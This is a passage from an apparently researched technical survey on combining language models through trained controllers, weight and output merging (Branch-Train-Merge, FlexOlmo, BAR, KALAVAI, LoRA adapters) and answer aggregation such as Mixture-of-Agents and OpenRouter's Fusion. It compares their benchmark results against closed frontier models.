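In five of the six comparisons, the controller led the strong model by 2.0 to 2.8 points. So it seems to have worked well with unfamiliar models, and its score fell because the best of them was weaker than GPT-5. With the second pool, it did much better than the untrained controllers, the closest of which on Humanity's Last Exam was Claude Opus 4.1 with 17.8%. The lead over GPT-5 on τ²-Bench is less certain, since OpenAI reports 84.2% for GPT-5 and Su and colleagues could reach only 77.7%.

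Su and colleagues did not test the trained controller with only open models, which the user who wants to avoid outside services would need. They did measure how well the controller follows preferences like that user's, and it scored higher than every untrained model. But that score combines correct answers with cost, speed and choice of tools, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the controller twice scored about two points higher than the strongest model in its pool. If it gained as much with a pool led by Qwen3-235B, the best open model tested with basic tools at 14.0%, it might reach about 16%, less than half of what it reached with GPT-5. This is a rough guess from two cases, and newer open models would raise the figure, but it suggests that a controller can't make up for a large gap in the strength of its pool.

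The training also used GPT-5 to check whether the controller's answers matched the correct ones. Someone without access to a closed model could probably replace GPT-5 in this step, because comparing an answer with a known solution is much easier than finding the solution.

### Small controllers are not narrow

A model is small if it has few parameters and narrow if it handles few kinds of task. Papers on small controllers make it easy to confuse the two. Trinity's coordinator is tiny by current standards, and Orchestrator-8B runs on a single graphics card, but both started as general language models trained on text about nearly everything.

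Other small controllers of 2025 and 2026 started the same way, including Zhou and colleagues' tool selector and the Conductor. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists another, ParaManager, which treats model calls and tool calls as the same kind of action and splits a task into parts that can run in parallel. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes training a language model to set milestones, plan and act, and reports the best results on seven benchmarks. Its results improved further with larger pools and more capable models.

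Trinity can make do with little extra training because the language model it sits on, Qwen3-0.6B, already represents questions from many fields in a usable form. The specially trained part is about 0.003% the size of that model. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could always tell from the language model's internal vector which of the four tests a question came from. This is an easy distinction, since programming problems and multiple-choice questions look very different, but it comes from the language model's own training. When they cut W from 10,240 numbers to 1,024, Trinity still scored 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.5% for the full version.

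Qwen3-8B scored only 3.2% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, so it knows little of the material. Given only written instructions, it still reached 30.6% by directing stronger models. A program that forwarded every question unchanged to GPT-5 would have scored about 23%, so some of that result required no understanding. The remaining seven points or so came from searching, running code and asking again. To do this, Qwen3-8B had to read questions in over a hundred subjects and decide what each one still needed, and shallow knowledge of many fields was enough.

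Su and colleagues also show that a weak controller can be worse than no controller. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with basic tools scored 74.0%, while the untrained Qwen3-8B directing the larger pool scored 68.9%. Special training recovered the loss. A controller can lose information when it reads the question or the returned answers, as with the decimal comma in the X-ray example.

A narrow controller would work for an assistant that handles a fixed set of requests. A hospital could write rules that send every foreign-language report to the translation model and every table of measurements to the charting program. Such a system fails when a patient asks for something its authors didn't foresee, and a general assistant gets such requests all the time. A person can also take the place of a general controller, as people already do when they combine specialist tools. The patient could paste the report into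 the translation model, copy the widths into the coding model and notice that 12 cm is absurd.

Without a person in that role, an assistant that handles any request needs one broad part, though that part can be small and lack deep knowledge. Developers built the controllers above from Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which are general models that anyone can already download. A policy that kept only the largest general models closed would leave these available, and a policy against all general models could not recall the copies already downloaded. None of these studies tested such a controller with a pool of strictly narrow models. Every pool they tested contained at least one model that could have planned the work and answered the question itself.

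## Can language models trained separately on different fields work as one?

The routers and controllers described so far connect finished models by passing text between them. Several research groups have tried to join specialists more closely, so that they choose each word of an answer together. Most of these groups wanted to train large models without a supercomputer, or to let organisations contribute to a model using data they can't share. Their experiments also show how far specialists from different makers could merge into one model.

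### Three ways to join models

The simplest way is to average the models' weights, another word for parameters. If several models have the same architecture, meaning the same number, size and arrangement of layers, every parameter in one has a counterpart in the others. A program can then compute

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ,

where θᵢ is the full list of model i's parameters and the shares wᵢ add up to 1. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than one specialist. The risk is that a parameter with one function in the first model may have another function in the second, so that their average performs neither.

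Another way is to run all the models and mix their outputs. A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The mixture is

p(next | text) = Σⱼ p(j | text) · pⱼ(next | text),

where pⱼ(next | text) is model j's probability for the next token and p(j | text) is the weight on model j. One way to set the weights is Bayes' rule:

p(j | text) = pⱼ(text) p(j) / Σᵢ pᵢ(text) p(i).

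Here pⱼ(text) is the probability that model j gave to the text so far, and p(j) is its starting weight. Suppose a medical model and a coding model start with equal weights and read "The shadow on the left lung measures 1.2". If the medical model gives that text nine times the probability that the coding model does, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. If the medical model then gives "cm" a probability of 60% and the coding model gives it 10%, the mixture gives it 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55%. If the medical model gives "px" (pixels) 1% and the coding model gives it 40%, the mixture gives it 4.9%. The weights would shift towards the coding model if the text turned into a program.

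A third way is to combine the separately trained parts in one network, with a router that chooses among them, as in a mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) trains several copies of a model on different data and keeps each copy's feed-forward parts as experts. It averages the rest of the copies' weights, then trains the combined network further so that the router learns when to use each expert.

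### Branch-Train-Merge

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained one model on eight kinds of text, including web pages and US court opinions. Halfway through the training budget, they made eight copies and trained each on a different kind of text, with no communication between the copies. They then mixed the copies' outputs with the formula above.

The baseline was a single model of the same size, trained on all eight kinds of text for the same number of steps. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With 1.3 billion parameters per model, the mixture averaged a perplexity of 14.6 over those eight kinds of text and eight new ones, compared with 16.3 for the single model.

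The mixture's larger size, 10.4 billion parameters across eight models, doesn't explain the result, because eight models of the same size trained on random portions of the same data averaged 18.9, worse than the single model. In a larger test, 64 specialists with 350 million parameters each together matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had used about 2.4 times as much computing time. Running only the eight most relevant specialists for each text barely reduced performance.

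Averaging the weights gave less consistent results. On the eight kinds of text used in training, a plain average of the 1.3-billion-parameter specialists had a perplexity of 18.0, compared with 14.2 for the single model. Giving larger shares to the more relevant specialists lowered it to 13.4, close to the 13.0 from mixing their outputs. When Li and colleagues skipped the shared phase of training and started all eight copies from the same random parameters, the averaged model's perplexity was in the thousands, so it was useless. Mixing outputs still worked in that test, with an average perplexity of 15.6. Specialists therefore need much less shared training for mixing than for averaging.

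Branch-Train-Merge sorted text by its source, and text from the web often carries no such label. Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, sorted documents into clusters by the words they contain, with the same K-means method that The Avengers later used for questions. The shared start was OPT, a general model from Meta. They trained one copy of it on each cluster and set the weights by

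p(j | text) ∝ exp(−dⱼ² / T),

where dⱼ is the distance from the text to the centre of cluster j and T controls how strongly the nearest clusters dominate. This saves computing, because the system can pick a few specialists without running the rest.

The baseline was OPT trained further on all the same web text. On six tests of classifying short texts by topic, sentiment or hate speech, it averaged 66.2%. Sixteen specialists together averaged 69.9%, the four nearest to each text 68.8%, and the single nearest one 65.4%. Running one specialist takes the same computation as running the baseline, so the specialists gained nothing on these tests at equal computation, although even the single nearest one beat the baseline on perplexity. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) applied the approach to languages and found a further gain from training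 specialists in several rounds that follow language families.

### FlexOlmo

Branch-Train-MiX needs all the data in one place for its last step, which a hospital or publisher may not be able to allow. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. The team is mostly from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its partner universities.

One method starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy of this public model and gives every layer two experts. One is the public model's own feed-forward part, which stays fixed, as do the attention parts. The other starts as a copy of that feed-forward part, and the owner trains it on private data. Because every owner trains a new expert alongside the same fixed parts, the experts work together when combined later, even though the owners never communicate.

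Each owner also builds one part of the router. The owner converts some private documents into vectors, averages them into one vector rᵢ, and adjusts rᵢ while training the expert. For a token with internal representation x, the combined network gives expert i the score rᵢ · x + bᵢ. The constant bᵢ is negative, so rᵢ · x must exceed the public model's score by a margin for the expert to rank higher. Shi and colleagues added bᵢ because owners compare their experts with the public model but not with each other's experts.

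To withdraw an owner's data, whoever runs the model deletes the expert trained on it, along with that expert's vector. Deleting the news expert lowered the score for writing news and barely changed the others. The owner can't withdraw the data from copies that other people have already downloaded. Some of the training data can also be extracted from the model. When Shi and colleagues prompted it with the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, it reproduced text from 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not been trained on them.

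The experiment simulated separate owners, but one team trained all seven experts. The experts were trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The fullest comparison uses the public model and three of the experts (mathematics, code and educational text).

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average of eight test groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
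| Mathematics specialist alone | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code specialist alone | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Averaged weights, adjusted for relevance | 18.5 | 14.8 | 42.2 |
| Mixed outputs (Branch-Train-Merge) | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with only public data for its last step | 16.8 | 6.4 | 40.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| One model, half of all the data, equal computation | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
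| One model, all the data, double the computation | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo trails the model trained on all the data by 3.7 points, so it gets about three-quarters of the improvement that pooling the data would bring. It scores 1.5 points higher than the model trained on the pooled data with equal computation. It is weakest at code, where it scores below the code specialist alone.

Shi and colleagues also tested two ordinary routers, in which a language model picks one specialist for each question. The better one averaged 40.8, less than the mathematics specialist alone. Each specialist had lost general ability during its extra training, so a wrong choice hurt performance. FlexOlmo can use different experts for each token and each layer, and it often uses the public expert as well. On a wider set of tests, FlexOlmo with all seven experts averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public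 model and 47.6 for mixed outputs.

### Experts for a finished chat model

The models in those experiments had learned only to continue text. Chat assistants go through more training, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on FlexOlmo, tried to add experts to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had this training. They trained four experts, for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and call the method BAR.

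FlexOlmo's method of keeping all shared parts fixed did not work here. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on its own subject, about the same as without any training, because it couldn't learn the new tokens that mark a tool call. Letting it change the layers that read and write tokens raised the score to 46.4. Reinforcement learning also required changing the attention layers. The experts therefore ended up with different versions of the shared parts, which Morrison and colleagues averaged before training a small router on 5% of the example answers from all four subjects.

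| Model | Code | Chat | Safety | Average of seven areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| Four experts joined by BAR | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 | 49.1 |
| Four specialists with averaged weights | 0.4 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| One model retrained on all the data | 59.6 | 43.2 | 90.4 | 50.5 |

BAR's average score is only 1.4 points below full retraining's, but its code score is almost ten points lower. BAR was also supposed to preserve the starting model's abilities, but its chat score fell by ten points. Averaging whole models produced one that hardly worked. Morrison and colleagues suspect that long training on separate subjects moved the models too far apart. Without the longest of those training phases, the averaged model scored 36.9.

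Developers can replace one of BAR's experts without changing the others. Replacing an early code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and left scores in the other areas almost unchanged. Running the model takes a lot of compute because it needs nearly every expert for each token. It averages 48.2 with four of its five parts active (the starting model counts as one), but 36.8 with three. Changing the starting model requires retraining every expert.

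The experts in BAR are also less narrow than their names suggest. When Morrison and colleagues trained the mathematics expert on mathematics answers alone, its chat score fell from 48.9 to 15.7 and its average over the seven areas fell below that of the starting model. They therefore mixed general chat examples into every expert's training. The experts that combined so well were broad models with an extra strength, and Morrison and colleagues didn't test whether strictly narrow models would combine as well.

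### Joining models after the fact

*KALAVAI* (Kumaresan, 2026) requires less of contributors. Each trains a full copy of the same starting model in any way they like and sends back the result. A router then learns from a small mixed sample how much weight to give each copy's output for every token. In the main experiment, three copies of a 410-million-parameter model were trained on code, science and fiction. Their combination had a prediction error of 2.218, practically equal to the 2.229 of one model of the same size trained on all three subjects. Averaging the copies' parameters gave 2.486, worse than the best single specialist (2.404). The method also combined models from 20 contributors, ten for languages and ten for fields.

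The near-tie flatters the combination, because it runs three models at once. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, slightly more than the three copies together, cut the best specialist's error by 10.9% after training on everything, and the combination cut it by 7.7%. Kumaresan also offers a formula for predicting the gain from joining specialists:

gain = 0.82 × divergence − 2.72,

where divergence is the percentage by which the specialists improved on the starting model in their own fields. It rests on six cases, and for the main experiment, with a divergence of 15.65%, it predicts a gain of 10.1% where Kumaresan measured 7.7%. It probably says more about direction than amount, namely that specialists who have learned little beyond the starting model gain little from joining.

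Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, do without training the router. They run labelled text from each field through the matching specialist and compute the router for each layer directly:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

X holds the internal representations of the tokens, Y records which field each token came from, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. XᵀX and XᵀY are sums over tokens, so the operator can add a specialist by adding its tokens' contributions to both sums, or remove one by subtracting them.

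This experiment comes closest to combining other people's models, because Fanì and Ersoy used specialists that a different group had published in MergeBench, a collection for research on merging. One set contains versions of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters and the other contains versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Each set covers code, mathematics, languages and following instructions, and its specialists share one base model and one maker. In one of the two settings, the joined model reached on average 104% of each specialist's score in its own field. This doesn't show how close the joined model comes to one trained on all the data.

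### Adapters from many contributors

LoRA adapters are easier to share than whole models. Each adds a correction to the base model's weights, so a program can apply several at once by adding up their corrections. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024) describes three ways to decide how much to use each existing adapter. The system can use them all equally, or train a classifier that matches each input to an adapter. The third method, Arrow, uses an adapter's weights to work out which inputs the adapter responds to most strongly, so it doesn't need the adapter's training data.

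Training data is the main difficulty when strangers contribute the adapters. Trained routers for adapters, like those for whole models, need updating whenever the set grows, as *LoRAWeaver* (2026) points out. Several methods that avoid this step still need the data used to train each adapter, which a contributor may not publish. Arrow needs neither router updates nor this data, but according to *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) it is slow, because it makes a separate choice at every layer. That paper proposes matching each request to one of a limited number of representative tasks, so that routing time depends on the number of tasks, which usually grows more slowly than the number of adapters.

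In *Adaptive Minds* (2025), the base model chooses adapters from short descriptions, as ChatGPT chose models in HuggingGPT. It calls the adapters as tools, several in a row if necessary. A contributor therefore needs to supply only an adapter and its description.

Adding adapters together may not combine what they have learned. *Position* (2025) argues this from a simplified mathematical model. Suppose one adapter has learned that a patient's doctor is Dr Silva, and another that Dr Silva works in Porto. Adding both to the language model doesn't enable it to say which city the patient's doctor works in. The argument covers equal shares and Arrow. A system that calls the first adapter and then the second could still connect the two facts, because the first adapter's answer becomes part of the text the second one reads.

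Contributors can also share trained prompts instead of changes to a model's weights. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), each module is a trained sequence of vectors that the system places before the user's text, and the base model never changes. The paper compares this method with merging the weights of specialists, which can carry one specialist's weaknesses into the combined model. On LiveCodeBench, the starting model scored 58.6, a specialist in following instructions scored 52.7, and a merge of that specialist with a science specialist scored 52.5.

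### What the contributors must have in common

In all these experiments, the combined models had the same architecture and vocabulary and, with few exceptions, started from the same pretrained model. Some methods depend on these similarities more than others.

Averaging weights requires the same architecture and a shared period of training, and even then it can fail if the models train apart for too long. An internal router needs feed-forward parts that accept and return lists of numbers in the same form, and parts from unrelated networks do not share a form. Kumaresan uses a program to check that all contributors start from an identical file, and reports that copies from different stages of the same training run already make the router's choices less clear, even where the loss in quality looks modest.

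Mixing outputs requires the least compatibility between models, since it uses only their output probabilities. The models could in principle have different architectures, but they need the same vocabulary because the formula adds up their probabilities for the same token. If one model treats "centimetres" as a single token and another splits it into "centi" and "metres", the sum has no clear meaning. None of these experiments tries to combine models with different vocabularies. Kumaresan mentions FuseLLM, which avoids the problem by training one model to imitate the outputs of several others. That requires a new training run and produces a single model in which the specialists are no longer separate.

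Unrelated developers sometimes meet these conditions by accident because many of them start from the same few open models. If a company made a legal model from Llama 3.1 8B, the starting point of UltraMedical, without changing its vocabulary, Fanì and Ersoy's results suggest that joining the two might work. A medical model made from Llama and a coding model made from Qwen could cooperate only by exchanging text, unless someone trained a new model on their outputs. None of these studies tested specialists whose makers had chosen their data, training methods and training length independently. The largest starting model had 9 billion parameters, so it is also unclear whether the gaps would stay small in models as large as the current leading ones.

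The shared starting model matters for breadth as well as compatibility. FlexOlmo uses its public expert for text that no specialist covers, and OPT, Llama and Gemma were all general models before anyone specialised them, so these collections include a general model, as a set of adapters does. In one small exception, Li and colleagues also trained a shared model of 125 million parameters only on JavaScript code, then made their eight specialists from it. Mixed together, these had a perplexity of 22.0, slightly better than the 22.7 of a single model trained on everything, but worse than the 20.0 of specialists that started from a model trained on all eight kinds of text. Models of that size are far too small to serve as an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether a narrow start would be enough for one.

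## Can open models that pool their answers match closed frontier models?

Models made from different base models can rarely be merged, but an aggregator can combine their answers. In 2024, a group of open-weight models combined this way ranked above the closed model GPT-4o on a widely used leaderboard. Later experiments suggest that this result is weak evidence of how well such groups handle hard problems. In most newer comparisons with closed frontier models (the most capable of their time), a closed model writes the final answer.

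### Mixture-of-Agents, layer by layer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged models in layers. Their default system used six large, general open chat models: two versions of Qwen1.5, WizardLM, Llama 3, Mixtral and dbrx.

In the first layer, each model answers the user's question alone. In the second, the same six models each receive the question again together with all six answers, and each writes a new answer. In the third, a single model, Qwen1.5-110B, reads the six new answers and writes the one that the user sees. The text that each layer passes on is

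xᵢ₊₁ = ⊕ⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ) + x₁,

where Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ) is the answer of model j in layer i, x₁ is the original question, and ⊕ collects the answers under a written instruction. The instruction warns that some answers may be biased or wrong, and asks for a better answer instead of a copy. The method needs no training.

If a question is 100 tokens long and each answer is 500, a model in the second layer reads 3,100 tokens, not counting the short instruction.

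| Layer | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 18,600 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,100 | 500 |
| Total | 13 | 22,300 | 6,500 |

If every open model charges $1 per million tokens, answering the question costs about 2.9 cents. Using one of these models alone would cost 0.06 cents, and a closed model charging $5 per million tokens read and $15 per million written would cost 0.8 cents. A version with two layers needs seven calls and costs about 0.7 cents. Wang and colleagues, using prices from May 2024, found that their two-layer version cost about as much as GPT-4o. The models in a layer can run at the same time, but the user sees nothing until the final model starts writing.

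In one example, a user wanted to talk about "Smooth", "a song by Rob Thomas". Llama 3's answer described the song as a collaboration with the guitarist Carlos Santana, and WizardLM's mentioned its 12 weeks at the top of the US chart. The final answer included both facts. Wang and colleagues also had Qwen1.5-110B pick the best of the six answers instead of writing a new one, which gave much worse results than combining them.

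### What the 65.1% measured

The open-only system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while GPT-4o scored 57.5%. The best of the six models alone, WizardLM, scored 51.3%.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions that resemble ordinary requests. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 estimates the probability that the system's answer is better than one from an earlier version of GPT-4. A system that does as well as the earlier version scores 50%. The judge tends to favor longer answers, so the main score corrects for length. Without the correction, WizardLM alone scored 62.3% and the combined system 59.8%. The corrected ranking agrees closely with human preferences.

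Many of these instructions have no right answer. For "How do you become an author?", the judge scored the six models' answers between 0% and 16%, and the combined answer 33%. An aggregator can do well on such a request by collecting good points from several drafts, but this may not help on a mathematics problem when all the drafts are wrong.

A high score on the benchmark does not show that a model is as capable as GPT-4o overall. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, trained further on preferences between answers, that scored 76.7% by itself, 19 points above GPT-4o. An ordinary Gemma 2 of similar size solved almost none of the competition mathematics problems in LLMRouterBench.

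Wang and colleagues tested their system on MATH, a set of competition problems with definite answers. WizardLM alone solved 54.4%, and the three-layer system with Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator solved 57.6%. Mixtral, the weakest model, gained far more, rising from 28.2% alone to 53.4% after reading the others' answers. They did not run a closed model on MATH, so the only evidence that the open pool beat closed models came from judged preferences, which were mixed. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, the open pool scored 9.25, between GPT-4o's 9.19 and GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31.

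### One strong model, asked several times

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an aggregator can also combine several answers from the same model, which Li and colleagues call Self-MoA. When Qwen1.5-110B combined six answers from WizardLM, Self-MoA scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The two-layer mix of all six models scored 59.1% with the same number of calls. Self-MoA also slightly outscored the three-layer mix, which needs almost twice as many calls.

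Wang and colleagues compared a mix of models with a single model, and the mix scored higher, 61.3% to 56.7%. They did not name the single model, but it was probably Qwen1.5-110B, because their figure for that model in another comparison is also 56.7%. In that other comparison, WizardLM's answers led to 63.8%, better than the mix. Whether a mix beats a single model therefore depends on which model the system asks repeatedly.

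Majority voting can make a group of models more accurate than its strongest member, or less accurate. If three models each answer 80% of questions correctly and make independent errors, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If their accuracies are instead 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority is right 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 79.2% of the time, which is worse than using the strongest model alone. An aggregator that reads the answers can do better than a vote if it recognises the strong one, but poor answers can still mislead it.

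Li and colleagues measured both effects on three tests with right answers: MMLU, MATH, and CRUX, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. They fitted the equation

t = a·q + b·d + c,

where t is the system's accuracy, q is the average accuracy of the models that supply answers, and d is the variety among their answers. Variety and accuracy both helped. Raising q by one standard deviation went with a gain of 2.6 points on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH. The same increase in d went with gains of 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 points. Adding a weaker model usually raises d and lowers q, so it often does harm.

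The same study comes closest to testing specialists. It combined Qwen2-7B, a small general chat model, with one open model specialised in code and one in mathematics. Li and colleagues tried 13 mixes of six answers each, with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator. The fourth row below is calculated from their scores.

| System | MMLU (%) | CRUX (%) | MATH (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B alone | 66.2 | 36.3 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
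| Coding model alone | 60.9 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics model alone | 54.4 | 27.9 | 69.6 | 50.6 |
| Best model for each test, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 | 61.7 |
| Best of the 13 mixes on average | 65.8 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Best model for each test, several answers, combined by Qwen2-7B | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 | 62.7 |
| Best model for each test, several answers, combined by the same model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 | 63.8 |

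On CRUX, the coding model scored higher with one answer than any mix did, and the mathematics model did the same on MATH. A router that recognised the type of question would have beaten every mix on average, using one call instead of seven. When a pool contains specialists, most of its models are weak on any given question, and their answers mostly make the combined answer worse. The mathematics model still answered more than half of the MMLU questions correctly, so narrower models would presumably help even less outside their own subjects.

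Mixing works better when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B both score about 66%. Combining three answers from each gave 70.7%, compared with 69.0% for six answers from Qwen2-7B and 71.3% for six from Llama. Li and colleagues also combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B and then added a second model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a weaker coding model lowered it by more than 1.5%.

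Results on formal logic favour variety more clearly. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested five models, two closed and three open. For each model, teams with varied members beat uniform teams with at least one method of exchanging answers, and the models with the weakest uniform teams gained the most.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

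Even an oracle fails when every model in the pool gets a question wrong. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β. A vote, a router or a cascade can't beat the oracle, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β, and its largest possible gain over the best single model is

(1 − β) − a,

where a is the best model's accuracy. Across 15 open and closed models on MMLU-Pro, β was 3% and the best model scored 85%, which left at most 12 points to gain. On a mix of easier tests, the best model scored 92.3% and at most 4.4 points remained.

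Researchers often judge a pool by how strongly the errors of each pair of models overlap, but Chen proves that this overlap doesn't determine β. Suppose two pools each have three models, every model misses two of four questions, and each pair within a pool shares exactly one miss. In the first pool, no model misses the first question and a different pair misses each of the others, so some model always has the right answer. In the second, all three models miss the first question and a different model misses each of the others, so no system that picks among their answers can exceed 75% accuracy.

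Models in real pools all fail on the same questions more often than the overlap between pairs of models suggests. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.7, on the MATH-500 problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% expected from a statistical model built from the pairwise overlaps. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The rate was 7.9% on programming problems with automatically checked answers. On GPQA Diamond, it reached 12.7% when the models had to write an answer instead of choosing from four options, since lucky guesses no longer counted. Adding more small models would help little with these questions.

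Reaching the ceiling is also difficult. On the easier tests, Chen's trained router scored 0.5 points higher than the best single model, but the uncertainty range for that gain included zero. When he gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose one for each question, it always picked the same model, the best one overall. However, when models were of equal quality, a varied group beat repeated answers from one model, which agrees with Li and colleagues' condition.

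An aggregator that writes a new answer can in principle exceed the ceiling. Sakana AI's Fugu-Ultra did so on the question about Heroes of Might and Magic III, when Gemini combined the correct halves of two wrong answers.

### What aggregation can and cannot produce

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, ask when combining several copies of one model produces an output that no single request could. They describe an output as a list of non-negative numbers, one for each characteristic, such as the share of papers on each topic in a reading list. A single copy is limited because it can't produce some outputs and because its user can describe what they want only in coarse terms. They prove that combining copies can help only if it does at least one of three things.

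**Combining answers from several copies of a model can produce an output that no single copy could.** Suppose a model can't list real papers without also inventing some. Three numbers describe each list. The first two measure different kinds of invention, and the third measures real papers. If one copy returns (1, 0, 1) and another returns (0, 1, 1), keeping only what the lists share gives (0, 0, 1), a list of real papers with no inventions.

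**Pooling can combine characteristics that a model doesn't produce together in one answer.** In an experiment by Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, GPT-4o-mini had to list papers split between complexity theory and macroeconomics, but the prompt could name only the broader subjects of computer science theory and economics. Joining two lists, one for each subject, gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The closest result from any single prompt was 74% and 0%. When one prompt could name the two narrow topics, it covered both about equally, and pooling no longer had an advantage.

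**Keeping only the results that two prompts share can remove material that always accompanies what the user wants.** When asked for papers on language processing, the model returned mostly recent deep learning papers and some on older language methods. When asked for papers on computer vision, it returned fewer deep learning papers and many on older vision methods. The papers common to both lists were almost all about deep learning. In the list from the closest single prompt, 11% of the papers were about older language methods.

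Doing one of these things doesn't guarantee a gain, and Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan give a stricter condition that determines whether there is one. Their results also show that keeping only what several answers share, as some debates among models do, adds nothing once a model has no limits on what it can produce. Joining different parts of several answers can still help a very capable model, because users will keep writing incomplete prompts.

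The theory mostly concerns copies of one model, and its simplest methods of combining answers are more mechanical than having a language model rewrite six drafts. With these methods, a characteristic that is absent from every input is also absent from the output. If no model in the pool can supply a chemical fact, taking the union or overlap of their answers won't produce it. The pool would need a search tool or an aggregator that can work out the fact.

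### OpenRouter's Fusion and other comparisons of 2026

The best-documented recent system of this kind is Fusion, from OpenRouter, the company whose automatic router did badly in LLMRouterBench. As Thomas describes it in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, several models answer in parallel, each with web search. A judge model lists where the answers agree, where they contradict each other, what each covers only in part, what only one of them noticed, and what all of them missed. A model then writes the final answer from that analysis.

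OpenRouter tested Fusion in June 2026 on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Each task has about 39 criteria, some of which subtract points for errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer three times. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were the only open models in the results below.

| Models that answered | Final answer written by | Score |
|---|---|---|
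| Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 69.0 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 67.6 |
| Opus 4.8, twice | Opus 4.8 | 65.5 |
| Fable 5 | Alone | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Alone | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Alone | 60.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | Alone | 58.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Alone | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Alone | 43.1 |

The cheaper panel in the fifth row came within a point of Fable 5 at half the cost. But the panel included a closed model, Gemini 3 Flash, and another closed model, Opus 4.8, wrote its final answers. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points from combining two of its own answers, as Self-MoA would predict, and scored slightly above the cheaper panel. The panel's score therefore doesn't show how much its two open models contributed. Fable 5's score covers only 93 tasks, because its content filters blocked the other seven.

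The benchmark may also be unstable. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reports much lower scores for the open models in an earlier run, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 40.6 and Kimi K2.6 at 27.3, both alone. GPT-5.5 scored about the same both times. Thomas doesn't explain why the open models gained 20 and 26 points, far more than the differences between the leading systems. In the May run, the same cheap panel scored 63.8 with Gemini 3 Flash writing the final answers, ahead of GPT-5.5's 60.4. That panel didn't use an Opus model, but Gemini 3 Flash is also closed.

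OpenRouter earns more when customers call several models. Its staff found that the models were coming across DRACO's grading criteria online, and blocked the sites that had them before running the June tests. Thomas notes that DRACO has no long-running tasks, on which Fable 5 is particularly strong.

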